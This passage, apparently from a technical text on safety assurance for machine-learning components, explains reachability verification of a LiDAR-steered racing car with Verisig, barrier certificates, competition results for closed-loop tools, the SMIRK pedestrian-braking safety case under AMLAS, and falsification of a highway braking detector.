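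The LiDAR scanner sends out laser rays in many directions and measures the distance to whatever each ray hits. A full scan has 1081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart. Ten times a second, the network receives distances from the scan and returns a steering angle of up to 15 degrees to either side. The car can reach 40 miles per hour, but Ivanov and colleagues held the throttle constant, limiting the car to about 2.4 metres per second. Their track is a square of hallways with a right turn at each corner.

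### Modelling the car and the scanner

For the car's motion they used a *bicycle model*, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. It has four state variables: the position (x and y), the speed v and the heading θ. With the values they found for their car, and with δ for the steering angle, the equations are:

```
rate of change of x = v cos(θ)
rate of change of y = v sin(θ)
rate of change of v = 1.633 × (2.4 − v)
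rate of change of θ = v tan(δ) / 0.45
```

The 0.45 is the distance between the axles, in metres. At the largest steering angle, the car follows a circle with a radius of about 1.7 metres. The full model also has a slip angle, the difference between the direction in which the car points and the direction in which it moves. The researchers set it to zero because most verification tools cannot handle the inverse tangent in its formula. This simplification did not significantly change the model's predictions.

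The observation model calculates what the scanner would report in each state. If a wall is a distance d away, a ray that leaves the car at an angle φ from the shortest line to that wall travels d / cos(φ) before hitting it. Near a turn, a ray could hit any of four walls, so the model compares the ray's direction with the directions of the two corners to determine which wall it hits.

This geometry is easy to write down but hard to analyse. Suppose a wall is 1 metre away and the car's heading is uncertain by 1 degree. A ray that points almost straight at the wall measures about 1 metre despite the uncertainty. But a ray at 75 degrees from the perpendicular measures 3.86 metres and one at 76 degrees measures 4.13, so the same uncertainty changes the reading by 27 centimetres. When a ray passes close to a corner, it may also be unclear which of two walls it hits. The analysis then has to follow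 both possibilities, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

### Turning the network into differential equations

Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig for the proof because they could not express the scanner model in any other tool of the time. Programs already existed for computing the reachable sets of differential equations, such as those that describe a car. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the tool, which rewrites the network as differential equations too, so that one program can analyse both.

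The method relies on a property of the sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) that each neuron in such a network applies to its weighted sum s. The slope of the sigmoid is σ × (1 − σ), so it depends only on the sigmoid's own value. Let a variable g start at 0.5, which is σ(0), and change as follows:

rate of change of g = s × g × (1 − g)

After one unit of time, g equals σ(s). If s = 2, g rises from 0.5 to 0.88. This time is artificial, and the car does not move while it passes. Verisig does the calculation for all neurons in a layer at once, uses the results to work out the weighted sums for the next layer, then resets every g to 0.5 and repeats the calculation. The racing car's networks use the hyperbolic tangent, a similar curve, for which g starts at 0 and changes at the rate s × (1 − g²). The method works only for smooth functions like these, which rules out the ReLU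 nodes of the aircraft networks.

The network and the car together now form a *hybrid system*, in which variables change continuously but the equations governing them switch at certain moments. No algorithm can compute the exact reachable set of every hybrid system, so Flow*, the program that Verisig uses for this calculation, computes an over-approximation.

### Following the car for seven seconds

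The car starts somewhere in a 20-centimetre-wide band in the middle of the hallway. It drives for seven seconds, long enough to take the turn and get about halfway along the next hallway. The goal is to prove that it never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall. The model tracks the car's centre of mass, which is 22.5 centimetres behind the front axle, so the car's body takes up part of this margin.

1. Take a slice of the starting band, half a centimetre wide.
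2. Use the observation model to compute the distances that the scanner could report from the states in this set. If a ray could hit either of two walls, continue with each case separately.
3. Pass the distances through the network's equations, layer by layer, to get the possible steering angles.
4. Hold the steering for a tenth of a second and pass the set of states through the car's equations. The result covers every moment of that interval as well as its end.
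5. If the set comes too close to a wall, the proof fails for this slice, and the researchers try again with narrower slices. Otherwise, go back to step 2 until seven seconds have passed.

Seven seconds involve seventy decisions by the network.

### Why reachable sets grow

In the lane example with N(x) = −0.9x, a crude tool raised a false alarm because it added the ranges of x and N(x) separately. This error grows over several steps. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.0, the network's output lies between −0.9 and −0.81, and the tool computes that the next state lies between 0 and 0.19. That range is 19 times as wide as the true one, which is 0.09 to 0.10. The next state could be 0 only if the vehicle were at 0.9 and the network gave its output for 1.0.

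At each step, the computed range becomes 1.9 times wider, while the true range shrinks to a tenth of its previous width. After five steps, the computed range runs from −1.24 to 1.24, so the tool reports that the vehicle may have left the lane, although the vehicle is almost exactly at the centre. Splitting the starting range into pieces does not help much, because each halving gains only about one more step. Seventy steps would require more than 10^18 pieces.

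A better remedy is to track how each value depends on the starting state. Let that state be x = 0.95 + 0.05e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The network's output is then −0.855 − 0.045e, with the same e, and the sum is 0.095 + 0.005e, which gives the true range, 0.09 to 0.10. Flow* does something similar with *Taylor models*, which represent each variable as a polynomial plus a small range for the remaining error. A real network is not a polynomial, so some error always remains and may still grow until the proof fails. The polynomials can also become very large, as a degree-five polynomial in twelve variables can have 6188 terms.

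This loss of information affects the choice between the two arguments. A component check that only establishes that inputs in one range give outputs in another discards the link between state and action, and a plant analysis that starts from those two ranges cannot recover it. A joint analysis can keep the link, but only if it carries the network and the plant through the calculation together. A network specification can also keep it by relating the output to the input, as in the requirement that N(x) stay within 0.1 of −0.5x. But someone must first find such a relation, and it is not obvious what it would be for a network that reads 21 distances.

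Verisig still needs small starting sets when a network behaves very differently from one starting point to another. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues met this problem with Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. They split the range of starting positions into 13 pieces and proved for 12 of them that the car always scores at least 90 points. The proof failed for the last piece, and a simulation from its outer end then scored 88, which confirmed that the car can fall short there.

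### What the tool could prove

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues trained sixteen controllers for the racing car by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and receives rewards or penalties. They penalised large steering angles outside turns, partly because smooth behaviour is easier to verify. They used two algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Each network has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons and receives 21, 41 or 61 rays instead of 1081.

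| Rays | Controllers | Proved safe | Not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 12 | 7 | 4 ran out of time; the tool crashed on 1 |
| 41 | 2 | 1, except for 2 of its 100 starting slices | 1 ran out of time |
| 61 | 2 | 0 | 2 ran out of time |

Across the seven complete proofs, the average time per slice ranged from 1.0 to 2.4 hours. Five controllers needed 40 slices of 0.5 centimetres, and the other two needed 100 slices of 0.2 centimetres. Proving seven seconds of driving safe therefore took between about 42 and 115 processor hours, although an 80-core machine could work on many slices at once. With 41 rays, a slice took 3.3 hours on average, and two slices had not finished after 24 hours.

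Only about a tenth of this time went into the network, and the rest went into the car and especially the scanner. Some smaller networks took longer to verify than larger ones because their runs produced more cases in which a ray could hit either of two walls.

### The verified controllers in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. The main difference was that the real hallway had reflective surfaces. When one of these deflects a ray, the scanner reports open space in that direction. The researchers tested the twelve controllers that use 21 rays. Each made ten seven-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unaltered hallway. The table groups these twelve controllers by whether they had a complete proof and, separately, by training algorithm.

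| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway as it was |
|---|---|---|
| 7 with a complete proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 without one | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

In the hallway as it was, one controller with a complete proof crashed in all ten runs, and another crashed in eight.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude from the runs with covered surfaces that the scanner model is fairly accurate without reflections and that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour. The high share of safe runs supports the first conclusion. But controllers without a proof were safe almost as often as those with one (90% against 91%), so the runs do not show that verified controllers are safer. This is not very surprising, since a missing proof usually meant only that the tool ran out of time.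 When the surfaces were left uncovered, the training algorithm was a much better predictor of a controller's safety than whether it had a proof.

How hard a controller was to prove safe may have been a better guide to its safety in the hallway than whether the proof succeeded. The five controllers proved safe with half-centimetre slices were safe in 45 of 50 runs in the unmodified hallway, while the two that needed narrower slices were safe in only 2 of 20. A controller whose reachable set spreads quickly reacts strongly to small changes in its input, and it might react just as strongly to a false reading. However, the first five were all trained with TD3 and the other two with DDPG, so the training algorithm could explain the difference equally well. Verisig could not prove two further DDPG controllers safe even with slices of 0.1 centimetres, yet each was safe in 8 of 10 runs.

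The proofs assume a scanner that never loses a ray, so the crashes do not contradict them. The model-validity claim failed instead. Kaur and colleagues later used this car and Verisig in their example of a holistic assurance case. They supported the dynamics model by noting that the car steers with its front wheels and drives at no more than 5 metres per second, conditions in which bicycle models work well. For the observation model, they relied on the scanner being noiseless and the hallway having a known shape, but the earlier experiments had already shown that the real scanner was noisy.

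Adding the reflections would make the model more realistic, but the safety property would no longer hold. When Ivanov and colleagues simulated runs with five random rays missing near the turn, the results resembled those in the real hallway. The controller that had crashed in all ten real runs stayed safe in 24% of the simulated ones, and two TD3 controllers with complete proofs stayed safe in 75% and 83%. So no sound tool could prove these controllers safe in the more realistic model. The researchers tried to train a network that tolerates missing rays, but neither training algorithm produced one. Verification would also be harder, because there are 20,349 ways to lose five of 21 rays, and different rays can fail at every step.

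*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) returns to the same car and classifies the reflections as adversarial noise, describing them as apparent gaps in the environment. Such errors are probably particularly harmful here, since the network uses openings in the walls to determine where to turn.

### Proofs without a time limit

Even with a perfect scanner, the proof would cover only one shape of hallway, one throttle setting and seven seconds of driving. Ivanov and colleagues suggest using the structure of the track to avoid analysing longer runs. If the car always left a turn in a state from which the next turn had been proved safe, one proof would cover any number of laps. The set of starting states would then have to include the car at top speed, in every position and heading it could have when leaving a turn.

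A *barrier certificate* offers another way to remove the time limit. It is a function B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, the system's motion makes it decrease.

To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the system would have to pass through a state where B is zero and rising, and the last condition rules this out for all time.

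For example, suppose the position in the lane problem changes continuously at the rate N(x) = −0.9x. The vehicle starts within 0.8 of the centre, and the lane ends at 1. The function B(x) = x² − 0.81 is at most −0.17 in the starting states and above 0.19 outside the lane. Where B is zero, at x = ±0.9, its rate of change is 2x × (−0.9x), or about −1.46. B therefore can't rise above zero, so the vehicle never leaves the lane. This argument doesn't require computing a reachable set, so no error builds up from step to step.

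Finding B is the hard part. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) found B for a simulated car that follows a straight path at constant speed. Its network receives two numbers, the car's distance from the path and its angle to it. They simulate the car from random starting points and fit a quadratic function that decreases along these runs. A solver then looks for a state in which the function does not decrease. If it finds one, they simulate from there and fit a new function. Otherwise, they look for an ellipse on which the function is constant and which encloses all the starting states but no unsafe ones.

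The method worked for networks with a thousand neurons. But if the search finds no suitable function, it does not show whether the car is safe.

Once someone has found B, its third condition can serve as a specification for the network. In the lane example, it requires only that N(0.9) be negative and N(−0.9) positive, so that the network pushes the vehicle back towards the centre. This is enough because the network corrects its output continuously. In the earlier version of the example, the network N(x) = −3x also pushed towards the centre, but it overshot between decisions. Tuncali and colleagues assume continuous correction for their car too, but a real controller updates at intervals.

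### What closed-loop tools can handle in 2026

Developers of closed-loop verification tools compare them every year in a friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted twelve problems on the same hardware. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. None of the problems includes a model of a laser scanner or camera, so even the smallest networks on the 2019 racing car have more inputs than any in the competition.

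| Problem | State variables | Time span and decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s, 50 decisions | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 5 s, 50 decisions | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s, 30 decisions | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s, CORA in 412 s |
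| The same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 6 s, 30 decisions | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s, 500 decisions | CORA proved it in 227 s, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s, 40 decisions | No tool proved it |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The quadrotor has three times as many as the pole on a cart, but the pole is harder to verify. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that so many decisions make the computed sets too large. They attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its safety rule, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA's simulations of the docking looked stable while its computed set grew uncontrollably, much as in the lane example. JuliaReach could prove that the spacecraft obeyed the rule only after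 the range of starting speeds was halved.

Splitting the starting set is still the usual way to limit the error. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1024 pieces. JuliaReach was too imprecise to prove the full problem and succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. The training method can also make a large difference. The developers trained the robust version of the robot's network on whole sets of states instead of single states, and CORA's proof for it was about 180 times faster.

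One disagreement between the tools comes from how they model the controller's timing, not from their precision. In the single-pendulum problem, the controller is supposed to update every 0.05 seconds. Three tools modelled these updates and proved that the controller meets the requirement. Another tool, immrax, can only handle a network that acts continuously, and under that assumption the same controller violates the requirement. An assurance case that used either result would have to show that its model of the timing matched the real controller.

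The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although some proofs have become faster. JuliaReach now takes 14 minutes instead of 40 on one double-pendulum problem. Solvers that check a network on its own can handle some much larger networks, partly because they pass a set through the network only once, without following it through the plant and back.

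## Pedestrian braking: a safety case for the detector

A network that detects pedestrians in colour pictures of 752 by 480 pixels has more than a million inputs, far too many for the closed-loop analysis used on the racing car. Engineers can still set a target for the detector, such as a maximum share of missed pedestrians, and measure on test pictures whether the detector meets it. This is the component-level argument with a statistical network specification, one that permits some errors. The argument works only if the car can still stop in time when the detector makes the permitted errors.

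*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case of this kind. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for a simulated car. A Swedish research institute and several companies built it and made the code, data and safety case public, with a warning never to use it in a real vehicle. A radar tracks objects ahead. When it predicts a collision within four seconds, YOLOv5, a detector with about 7.5 million trained parameters, searches the latest camera frame for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check for impossibilities, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

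The operating conditions are deliberately narrow: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright.

### From stopping distance to a network specification

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary pedestrian. It can brake at 8 m/s², and 0.3 seconds pass between a camera frame and the start of braking. The pedestrian becomes visible at 60 metres, and the camera delivers ten frames a second.

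```
braking distance       20² / (2 × 8)          = 25 m
travel during delay    20 × 0.3               =  6 m
distance needed        25 + 6                 = 31 m
distance to spare      60 − 31                = 29 m
travel per frame       20 / 10                =  2 m
tolerable misses       29 / 2, rounded down   = 14
```

The first frame arrives at 60 metres. The fifteenth, at 32 metres, is the last that leaves enough room to stop. The network specification therefore requires the detector to recognise the pedestrian in at least one of these 15 frames. Any detector that meets this specification prevents the collision if the assumptions about the car and the visibility hold.

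The number of tolerable misses depends heavily on those assumptions. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 56 metres, and the detector can miss only twice. The limit is also two misses on a dry road if the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 35 metres ahead. At 30 metres, no detector can prevent the collision.

### Why a per-frame target is not enough

Targets for detectors usually apply to individual frames, but two detectors with the same per-frame accuracy can differ greatly in safety. Suppose two detectors each miss the pedestrian in 7% of test frames. The first detector's misses are independent, so its chance of missing a pedestrian in all 15 frames is 0.07^15, or about 5 in a billion billion. The second detects everyone except people in dark clothing, who appear in 7% of the test frames. It misses them in every frame, so the car will hit them unless the driver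 brakes.

Real misses tend to cluster because consecutive frames show the same person in the same clothes and light, against nearly the same background. A per-frame target can also be too strict. A detector that misses every second frame is 50% accurate and would fail a 93% target, but it would still be safe because it delays braking by only one frame, or 2 metres.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York, and did not derive SMIRK's targets from a count of tolerable misses. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem.

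1. Scoping. The developers describe the system, its surroundings and the network's role. They then state which system safety requirements the network must help to satisfy, without yet mentioning any machine-learning measure.
2. Requirements. They turn these into measurable targets for performance and for robustness, which means performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. They also validate the targets, either through expert review or by simulating a system that obeys them.
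3. Data. They write requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data, and a report that justifies them. They then assemble three separate data sets, for development, internal testing and independent verification. A log records how they produced the data, and a validation report compares the sets with the requirements.
4. Learning. They train the network, log their design decisions and test the result on the internal test data.
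5. Verification. A separate team tests the network on data that the developers have never seen, or proves properties of it. This team looks for realistic ways to make the network fail, and it keeps a log of its methods and results.
6. Deployment. The developers install the network in the system and test it in a set of operational scenarios. They also keep a log of the errors they expect from it and how the system should respond.

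Each stage ends with a written argument based on a template. The whole process produces 34 items, including documents, data sets and the network itself.

Stages 3 to 5 support the first premise of the component-level rule, that the network satisfies its specification. The second premise, that every network satisfying the specification keeps the system safe, depends mostly on stage 2. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues present an earlier version of the method in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. They stress that the claim must be about safety requirements and not simply about the network's performance. A high score is therefore evidence of safety only once someone has shown why that score is enough.

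### Where SMIRK's numbers come from

SMIRK's system-level requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This is weaker than requiring no collision, since a car can brake and still hit someone. Borg and colleagues identify two hazards, missing a pedestrian and ghost braking, which is braking when there is no pedestrian. They rate a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can brake. That controllability rating is generous, since emergency braking matters most when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian. The driver cannot counteract ghost braking.

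The table lists the numerical requirements for the detector, which apply once the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds.

| Requirement | Origin |
|---|---|
| The four-second threshold itself | An earlier braking system; checked against braking distances |
| 93% accuracy within 80 m | An example in the AMLAS guidance; checked in early trials and system tests |
| At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m | Inspired by earlier research |
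| False positives in at most 0.1% of frames within 80 m | Inspired by earlier research |
| At most one miss in 99% of five-frame sequences, within 80 m | Adapted from a study of pedestrian crossings |
| Position correct to within 50 cm, within 80 m | Adapted from the same study |
| At least 10 frames per second | Faster processing would hardly shorten the stopping distance |

Only the first and last rows are clearly connected to braking. The 80-metre range fits too, because a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. With the braking and delay assumed above, that car needs about 30 metres to stop and can tolerate 24 consecutive misses. The 93% figure does not follow from this calculation. Hawkins and colleagues give it only to illustrate what a performance requirement might look like, and their guidance says such examples are for clarification.

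The requirement on five-frame sequences is the most relevant to braking, because it limits repeated misses. But it lets 1% of sequences fail, and if the failures all involve the same 1% of pedestrians, the car will never brake for those people. Four robustness requirements state that the detector must work throughout the operating conditions and regardless of a pedestrian's upright pose, size or appearance, but they set no numerical targets of their own.

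To validate the requirements, Borg and colleagues held a formal inspection, in which reviewers from the partner organisations read the document separately and then discussed it. Simulation, the other option in AMLAS, would have tested the second premise more directly. Engineers could have replaced the network with an artificial detector that barely meets every target and makes its permitted errors at the worst moments. If it missed 1% of pedestrians from the first frame to the last, the simulated car would have hit them, showing the reviewers that the targets were too weak. Searching for detector errors that cause collisions would serve the same purpose.

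Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a fuller derivation for a stop-sign detector. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparing the car with a careful human driver. They divide that number by the number of signs a car meets in 1000 miles to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The frame rate, the decision software and the braking distance then determine how many frames must contain a correct detection.

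The example omits this calculation, however, and requires detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, which again ignores whether misses cluster. It then converts this and two other requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed objects with false or poorly placed detections. Paterson and colleagues say developers must justify this threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements. A single score makes that harder, because a detector can offset missed signs with fewer false detections.

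### Data requirements as evidence

Training data largely determines what a network does, so stage 3 also sets requirements for the data. Borg and colleagues wrote roughly twenty, with a table linking them to the detector's requirements. The data must include partly hidden pedestrians, and pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle, and at every speed from standing still to 15 km/h. It must represent all the types of pedestrian that occur in the operating conditions, with a fair balance of gender and age. The boxes that mark pedestrians may be at most 10% larger than necessary.

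They generated the data in the simulator, which has eight suitable human figures. Each figure walks or runs through the same 616 scenarios, which makes 4,928 in total. Another 100 scenarios show simple shapes such as cones and cubes, which SMIRK should ignore. The three data sets contain different figures:

- development: three adults, a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes
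- internal testing: a casually dressed woman and a man in business-casual clothes
- verification: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker

With this split, the verification data tests whether the detector works on people it has never seen. But the three sets meet the requirement to represent all types of pedestrian only when combined. The training data contains no children or construction workers. AMLAS requires developers to show that each set meets the data requirements, and checking the development set separately would have exposed this gap before training.

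The non-pedestrian examples are even more limited. A simulator contains only what someone adds to it, so the detector never had to distinguish a pedestrian from a deer, a road sign or a bush. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is an open question how to specify such examples for simulated data.

### Test results

An independent team tested the detector on 208,884 verification frames, both alone and with the check for unfamiliar objects.

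| Requirement as written | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% accuracy within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives in at most 0.1% of frames | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most 1% of five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements, but their results tables use a 3% limit for the last row, while the requirement as worded in the preprint implies 1%. With a 1% limit, neither version meets all four targets, because the detector alone produces too many false positives and the check causes too many repeated misses.

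The misses were also strongly clustered. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed 210 of 152,186 pedestrians. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more, but the measured share was about 70 times as high. The stopping-distance calculation needs the length of the longest run of misses, which the paper does not give. That length would also have to be converted for a moving car, because the car stood still in all the recorded scenarios. Over 14 frames, a pedestrian running at 4 m/s covers less than 6 metres, while a car at 20 m/s covers 28.

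The number of frames also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The pedestrians in the verification data come from 1,848 scenarios with three simulated people. Even if these scenarios had been independent, random encounters and the detector had recognised the pedestrian in time in all of them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 600 encounters.

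### The check for unfamiliar objects

The second network is an *autoencoder*. It compresses the part of the frame around a detected object into 1,024 numbers and then reconstructs the original from them. Because it learned to do this on the training data, it reconstructs unfamiliar objects less accurately. If the mean squared error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK classifies the object as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and does not brake for it. The developers switched the check off for objects closer than 10 metres because it could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at that range.

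The check rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification data. Most of the remaining false positives were distant children. The detector had found them, but the box it drew did not match the true one closely enough to count as correct. Braking for these children would be right, so a false positive in the frame-by-frame test does not necessarily mean ghost braking on the road.

The price was a larger number of missed pedestrians, as the results by subgroup show.

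| Subgroup in the verification data | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Male construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Running (3 m/s or faster) | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Cut off by the edge of the frame | 16% | 22% |
| Closer than 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The system recognised 99.4% of children within 80 metres, the required range. Its overall figure for children was the worst of the three, but Borg and colleagues examined children separately and found that 4,035 of the 4,329 missed children were more than 80 metres away.

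The construction worker is the more serious problem. The check added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved him. Since all three pedestrian figures appear in the same scenarios, he should account for about a third of the 87,012 pedestrian frames at that range. His miss rate there is then about 9%, which is above the 7% limit but can't be seen in the average over all three figures.

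His clothes are a likely reason, since the autoencoder's training data included nobody dressed for construction work. The autoencoder is meant to reject unfamiliar objects, and it cannot distinguish them from unfamiliar pedestrians. Once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as anomalous for the rest of the encounter. One wrong rejection can therefore prevent braking altogether, no matter how many missed detections the stopping distance would allow.

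### System tests in simulation

For stage 6, Borg and colleagues tested the complete system with the car moving. Their parameters for pedestrians, such as starting point, speed, direction and appearance, allow 2,430 combinations. They chose 25 scenarios meant to cover every pair of parameter values, and 13 more with simple shapes. They then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

SMIRK never braked for a shape. In all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it braked at the first frame after the radar's warning, but in two the car still hit the pedestrian. One pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.11 m/s before the impact. The other started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which slowed from 16 to 15.99 m/s before the impact. Both tests counted as passes because the criterion was that SMIRK starts to brake.

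These tests support the claim that the parts work together. They do not show how many misses the car can tolerate, because the detector never missed a pedestrian when a miss could have led to a collision. So neither the inspection nor the simulation tested how the permitted error rates relate to collisions. Borg and colleagues also gave all pedestrians one radar signature and all shapes another, and they warn that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

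### What a written specification is good for

Weak targets still help engineers in ways that a purely holistic argument does not, for example in finding gaps in the data. Picardi and colleagues give the example of a detector that has failed on pedestrians pushing bicycles. The developers then require enough training examples of such pedestrians, and count them. If they knew only that the car had hit somebody in a simulation, they would not know which pictures to collect.

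A specification also gives a supplier a target. In the SMIRK project, one company led the network's development and another led its verification. They could work separately because they had agreed in writing what the network should do. A car maker that buys a detector is in a similar position, and may need to choose a supplier before it has a complete car to test.

A specification helps to locate the fault when something goes wrong. With the braking and delay assumed earlier, a car that reacted at once to the pedestrian running towards it would have hit her at about 8.5 m/s, but SMIRK's car had barely begun to slow down when it hit her. The detector recognised her in the first frame after the radar's warning, so the delay probably came from the radar or the brakes, and retraining the network would not help.

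Four of the 25 system tests used the construction worker, and SMIRK braked for him every time. An argument based only on those tests would have left out the problem with the autoencoder, which showed up in the results from more than 67,000 separate frames of him.

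## Highway braking: finding the detector errors that cause collisions

The tests of SMIRK did not show which missed detections would cause a collision. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) first simulate the car to find the situations in which a detector error could cause a collision, and then look for errors only in those situations.

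A simulated car approaches a stationary car on a highway. Radar measures the distance between them up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the braking system relies on a camera and a neural network that detects whether there is a car in the image. If the network detects one, the system first warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does not. The approaching car starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres away, and the system-level property is that the distance never falls to zero.

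### A perfect detector and a useless one

Speed and distance are only two numbers, so many combinations of them are easy to simulate, but the pictures make the problem hard. Dreossi and colleagues therefore begin without pictures and replace the network with two artificial detectors.

1. Simulate the car with a detector that is always right. If a starting situation still ends in a collision, the rest of the system is at fault and a better network would not help.
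2. Simulate the car with a detector that is always wrong. If a situation stays safe, the detector's errors do not matter there.
3. Keep the situations that are safe with the first detector and end in a collision with the second. Dreossi and colleagues call these the *region of uncertainty*.
4. Generate pictures that match these situations, and look for ones that the real network misclassifies.
5. Replay the misclassified pictures in the closed loop with the real network. A collision is a counterexample for the actual system. If there is none, update the region and search again.

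Step 2 treats constant error as the worst case. This is reasonable for a braking system, where a correct detection can only make the car brake earlier, but it might not be for a steering network, where an intermittent error can do more harm than a steady one. The search also covers only roads with another car on them, so it cannot find ghost braking, where the system brakes for a car that isn't there.

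### Searching a small space of pictures

For step 4, Dreossi and colleagues used pictures of a desert road with one car on it. They varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested two networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3, both trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures.

They generated 1000 pictures, with settings chosen to cover the space more evenly than random ones would. They then interpolated the results to get a simple function that predicts, for any setting, whether the network will recognise the car. On 300 random test pictures, the function's predictions were wrong 26 times for AlexNet and 52 times for Inception-v3. The function takes little compute to evaluate and shows where errors cluster. AlexNet, for example, recognised cars in either lane more reliably than cars in the middle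 of the road, perhaps because its training data included too few cars in that position. Inception-v3 recognised more cars overall, but the search found an isolated error surrounded by correct answers.

Connecting the two halves of the search requires matching pictures to situations, which Dreossi and colleagues did by hand. For instance, a starting distance of 40 metres corresponds to 0.2 on the distance scale. AlexNet missed a car in the middle of the road at that distance and a brightness of 0.2, so they replayed this picture with a car starting at 25 mph.

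### Harmful and harmless misses

The table gives Dreossi and colleagues' results for AlexNet. The last column is the smallest distance between the cars during the run. A negative value means that the simulated car drove through the obstacle.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 m |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 m |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 m |
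| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 m |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 m |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 m |

The last three are misclassifications too, but they did no harm. When Dreossi and colleagues moved the obstacle in the second run from the middle of the road to the right, AlexNet recognised it and the car stopped 9.09 metres short. Inception-v3's isolated error did not matter because it occurred at a distance of 4.88 metres, where the system uses the radar.

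Each of these runs specifies a single picture. A camera taking ten pictures a second would take about nine more while the car covered the 10 metres from its starting point to the radar's range, and one correct detection might be enough to start the braking. But AlexNet would probably have missed the obstacle in those pictures too, because its errors depended on the obstacle's sideways position and the brightness, which change little during the approach.

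The collisions also depend on the simulated brakes. With the braking and delay assumed in the pedestrian example, a car needs about 25 metres to stop from 40 mph. The radar alone would then prevent every collision from beyond 30 metres, even if the camera missed every car. A collision from 25 mph implies that the simulated car slowed by no more than about 2 m/s² on average over the last 30 metres, unless it had sped up first. Anyone who uses this method to decide which detector errors matter therefore has to validate the brake model first.

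In a second study, a car in a driving simulator had to brake for cows. Its network correctly classified 95% of about 200 validation pictures. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's position and rotation and the redness of the picture, and found a cluster of errors and one isolated error. They then replayed the misclassified pictures directly, without using the two artificial detectors from the first study. In most of those runs, the car hit the cow.

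Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same decomposition could also support a proof of safety if a verifier replaced the simulations and some procedure covered the whole region of uncertainty, but they leave this to future work.

### A component-level case for the same car

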